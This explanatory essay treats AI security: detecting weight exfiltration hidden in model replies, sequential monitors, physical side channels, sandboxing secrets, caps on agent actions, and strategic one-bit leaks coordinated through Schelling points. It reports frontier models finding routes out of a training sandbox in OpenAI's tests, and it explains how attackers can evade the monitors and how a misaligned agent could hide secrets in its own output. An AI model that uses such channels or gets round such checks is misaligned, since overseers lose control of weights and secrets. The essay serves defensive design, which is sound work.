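In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who controls an inference server and hides the model's weights in its replies. If the provider sends a terabyte of text a day and the attacker can use all of it to carry weights, the attacker can copy out a one-terabyte model in a day.

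Their defence relies on being able to reproduce a model's replies. For each token it writes, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one using random numbers. Those numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. An honest server with the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same reply again. If an attacker replaces "fast" with "quick" to signal a 1, the two replies won't match.

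The check has four steps:

1. A gateway records every prompt and reply, along with the seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random and runs its own copy of the model on them.
3. It compares each token with the one that the seed should have produced.
4. Staff investigate any large discrepancies.

Checking a reply takes less computing time than writing it, because the trusted server has the whole text and can process every position at once. The server also needs to check only a small sample. A terabyte a day is 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes each. If 1 percent of them carry hidden data, a random sample of 0.02 percent will contain about 1,000 of the messages that do.

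Servers that aren't leaking data also produce mismatches. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one is chosen. This left about 2 percent of tokens uncertain in Rinberg and colleagues' experiments. The trusted server has to accept more than one token at those positions, and an attacker can encode data in the choice between them.

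Counting the acceptable tokens gives a limit on the leak. If A_t is the set of tokens that the server would accept at position *t*, then:

hidden bits in a reply ≤ Σ log₂ |A_t|

If a model can freely choose each token from a vocabulary of 131,072, one token can carry 17 bits and a hundred tokens can carry 1,700. If the check allows only one token at 98 of those positions and either of two tokens at each of the other two, the hundred tokens can carry only 2 bits. Like Millen's formula for covert channels, this limit holds however the data is encoded.

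In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a freely available model, the check reduced the leak to less than 0.5 percent of what the attacker could otherwise have sent. At that rate, stealing the one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be valuable when the last piece arrives.

The false positive rate is less clear, since the paper's abstract gives it as 1 percent and the main text as 0.01 percent. The difference matters because the check flags individual tokens. If its errors are independent, a rate of 0.01 percent produces a false alarm in about 5 percent of honest 500-token replies, while a rate of 1 percent produces one in more than 99 percent of them.

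The guarantee requires that the attacker cannot alter the records, interfere with the trusted server or predict which replies it will check, and has no other way to send data out, such as the timing of the replies. It also covers only tampering with the server. If the model itself chooses "quick" to signal a 1, the trusted copy will produce the same word, and the check will find no mismatch. The check therefore protects weights from an intruder but does not stop a misaligned agent from hiding a secret in its own emails.

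### Adding up mismatches

Rinberg and colleagues left open how operators should combine suspicious tokens from many replies. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a method like the port-scan detector. Their monitor records whether each reply has a mismatch at a position where the top two tokens were not nearly tied, since rounding is less likely to explain such a mismatch. They first measure how often honest replies contain one.

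The monitor's evidence starts at 1, and each reply multiplies it by:

1 + λ(A − *q*)

Here A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, and *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one. The monitor sets λ from earlier replies. If *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5, a reply with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. When exactly one honest reply in ten has a mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200. With the settings used in the tests, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. This limit holds only while the prompts, the model and the server software stay like those used to measure *q*.

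When attackers did not know the seed, the monitor caught them in all 1,000 simulated runs on each of four models, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and it raised no false alarms. By comparison, a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first token in Rinberg and colleagues' most suspicious category flagged nearly every honest run.

An attacker who knows the seed can restrict itself to near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor still caught every such attacker that leaked about 0.026 bits per token within 250 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none, even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's honest replies contain more of the mismatches the monitor looks for.

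At 0.030 bits per token, sending out a terabyte of weights would take more than 260 trillion tokens, while a 256-bit key would take about 8,500, or roughly 30 replies of the average length in the tests. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore conclude that such low rates could adequately slow model theft but would not protect small secrets.

### Radio, vibration and cooling water

Checking replies does not help if data can leave by another route. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, addresses this problem in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The proposal concerns a data centre whose owner may be violating a hypothetical international agreement on how countries may use AI chips. Inspectors monitor the data centre's network cables, but the owner may have hidden devices that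 send data by radio, through vibrations in the floor, or along power cables and cooling pipes. Some of these routes are fast. In one experiment, sound waves carried 17 megabits per second through 6 centimetres of steel.

Blocking every such signal would be very expensive, so MIRI proposes tolerating a few kilobits per second. That is too slow to be useful for training a model across several sites, and at 5 kilobits per second a model with 70 billion weights takes over three years to steal. The calculation uses a standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel:

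C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the bandwidth, or the width of the frequency range the sender can use, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To hold a sender with a billion hertz of bandwidth to 1 kilobit per second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Inspectors can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and add noise with jammers. They can also install sensors to detect transmissions and search the hardware for hidden devices.

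The inspectors have an advantage because they need to find only one violation. If 1 percent of servers contain a hidden transmitter and a search always finds it, searching 300 servers at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But a search may miss a device buried inside a chip, and MIRI is unsure whether even taking components apart would reliably reveal the best-hidden ones. MIRI estimates that parts would cost less than 1 percent as much as the computers, based on a three-week research project rather than a working installation.

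The tolerated rate suits the agreement's purpose of preventing undeclared training and use of AI models. It would be far too high for a data centre that had to protect a key, because at that rate the key could leak in a twentieth of a second.

### Removing the channel

In October 2026 OpenAI cut off live internet access during training of its most advanced models, rather than slowing the flow of data. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the decision followed a series of incidents. The models now train with a stored copy of the web, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). A stored copy helps because even reading a live website sends data out. If a model can request any of 1,024 pages on a site, its choice of page can send 10 bits to whoever runs the site.

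Cutting the connection did not completely isolate the models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes tests in which the company's strongest models looked for weaknesses in the new setup. They found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming training.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for three stages, from research to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In 35 seconds at 1 megabit per second, a model could send only 0.0004 percent of a trillion weights, but it could send more than 130,000 keys.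 A fast shutdown is therefore a good backup for protecting weights, but keys have to be out of the model's reach beforehand.

An agent that books flights or answers email cannot work with a stored copy of the web, but its operator can still keep particular secrets from it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, highlights a principle from Anthropic's description of its own products: an agent cannot leak a password that never enters its sandbox. A separate program outside the sandbox can add the password to requests that the operator permits. The agent can then use the account without reading the password, so it cannot leak the password no matter how many bits it can send.

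The permitted connections still need attention. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures involving connections it had deliberately allowed. An agent that cannot read a bank password may still be able to make harmful payments through the program that holds the password.

### From data to actions

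An operator can cap actions in the same way as data. If an agent can take at most *n* actions of some kind and each can do at most *h* of harm, then:

total harm ≤ *n* × *h*

The first section's cap on the total paid to a supplier also works without judging the agent's intent. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divided the risk from agents into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It argued that better training and safeguards had reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage kept growing as agents gained more access. Caps reduce the possible damage even if the operator doesn't know how likely a failure is.

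Caps work best when harm grows with volume. If a program starts two copies of itself and every copy does the same, more than a million copies are running after 20 rounds and the computer has probably stopped responding. A cap of 50 processes stops the growth in the fifth round. A cap on file changes similarly limits how many of a company's documents an agent can delete one by one.

| Cap | What it limits | What one permitted action could still do |
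|---|---|---|
| 2,000 dollars a day | Fraud through many small payments | Pay a 900-dollar bribe |
| 20 file changes an hour | Mass deletion | Replace the bank account number on every future invoice |
| 3 new permissions a week | The gradual spread of access | Make an outsider an administrator |
| 50 running processes | Overloading a computer | Start a program that wipes its disk |

The last column shows where caps fail. Suppose the worst action available to an agent would cost the company 10 million dollars. A cap of five such actions a day still allows a daily loss of 50 million. The operator has to make each action less harmful, for example by keeping backups so that staff can undo a deletion. For actions that nobody can undo, the operator can require a person's approval, as Anthropic does when it requires two people to authorise access to model weights. That brings back the need for judgement,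 but only for a small number of actions.

The cap must also cover everything the agent can trigger, including other agents. If an agent with a cap of 2,000 dollars a day can start ten others with the same cap, the real limit is 22,000 dollars a day. If the agent can raise its own cap, there is no limit.

### When one bit is enough

Even a very low cap on data may leave room for a serious leak. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) returns to Lampson's example of a customer whose hired program can hide information in its bill. Suppose the customer limits the hidden message to one bit per bill. An ordinary program doesn't favor any particular piece of the customer's records, so it might leak something useless. A capable agent can work out which single fact would do the most damage, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and leak that.

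The receiver has to know which question the bit answers. Two agents with similar knowledge may settle on the same question without discussing it, just as two friends who lose each other at a station may both wait under the big clock. Game theorists call this kind of obvious choice a *Schelling point*. Because the agents don't have to send the question, they can use all of the channel's capacity for the answer.

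Schroeder de Witt accepts the comparison to data compression, with common knowledge as the codebook, and he does not dispute the mathematics of capacity limits, which already allow for any code. He objects to designers then assuming that a small leak must mean small harm. That assumption fails when the sender chooses what to leak based on its consequences.

Even before AI agents, a human spy could write a program that leaks the one fact that matters, and the small message criterion from the previous section was meant for such short secrets. But the spy has to decide in advance what the program should look for, whereas an agent can read ten thousand documents that nobody outside has seen and then decide which fact is the most damaging. The paper's argument is theoretical, with no experiments, so it does not show how often today's agents could agree on a question without prior contact.

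### Three conditions, applied to the weights and the key

Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The sender is not strategic, so it will not pick out the most harmful fact.
2. The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact available.

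An operator can rarely rely on the first two conditions for either the weights or the key, because the thief may be a skilled person or a capable model, and it is well known that the weights and the key are worth stealing. The operator therefore has to rely on the third condition.

Limiting how fast data can leave often protects the model's weights. At 1 megabit per second, a thief who goes unnoticed for a month gets about a third of a trillion-weight model, which is probably not enough to run it. Schroeder de Witt agrees that ordinary capacity limits are sound when the harm is spread over trillions of bits, as it is here. But a limit has to be judged by the most harmful fact that could leak, and a strategic thief who cannot get the weights may take something smaller. Ten pages of notes on how the company trained the model contain about 240,000 bits and would leak in a quarter of a second.

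If the agent can read the key, the third condition almost never holds. An operator who replaces a 256-bit key every week and wants at least half of it to stay secret must limit leaks to about 0.0002 bits per second, far less than ordinary emails can carry. The first section's code of two email greetings was slow enough, but only if the agent had no other channel. Keeping the key out of the sandbox is safer because it doesn't depend on finding every channel.

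A yes-or-no fact is even harder to protect, and the third condition as stated is too weak for it. If both answers are equally likely, the fact contains one bit, but a leak of half a bit can let the receiver guess correctly 89 percent of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt gives the stricter requirement that the channel carry almost no information about the fact. For rare facts, even a tiny leak is too much, because the fact itself contains so little information. Whether a particular person has an illness that affects one in a thousand contains only about 0.011 bits on average.

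He expects the problem to grow as AI improves. Better monitors can find more channels and reduce their capacity, but better agents can make more use of what remains. This seems right for secrets that an agent must read to do its job, such as a patient's diagnosis. It is less of a concern for passwords, since even a more capable agent cannot leak one it has no way to obtain.

Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers may have to limit harm directly where they cannot prevent communication. Caps on actions can limit the harm when the receiver is another of the operator's own agents, just as a limit on payments would restrict the damage from the hidden code in Gligor's check-printing program. But when the receiver is an outsider, such as a blackmailer who learns a diagnosis, the operator cannot control what the outsider does with the information.
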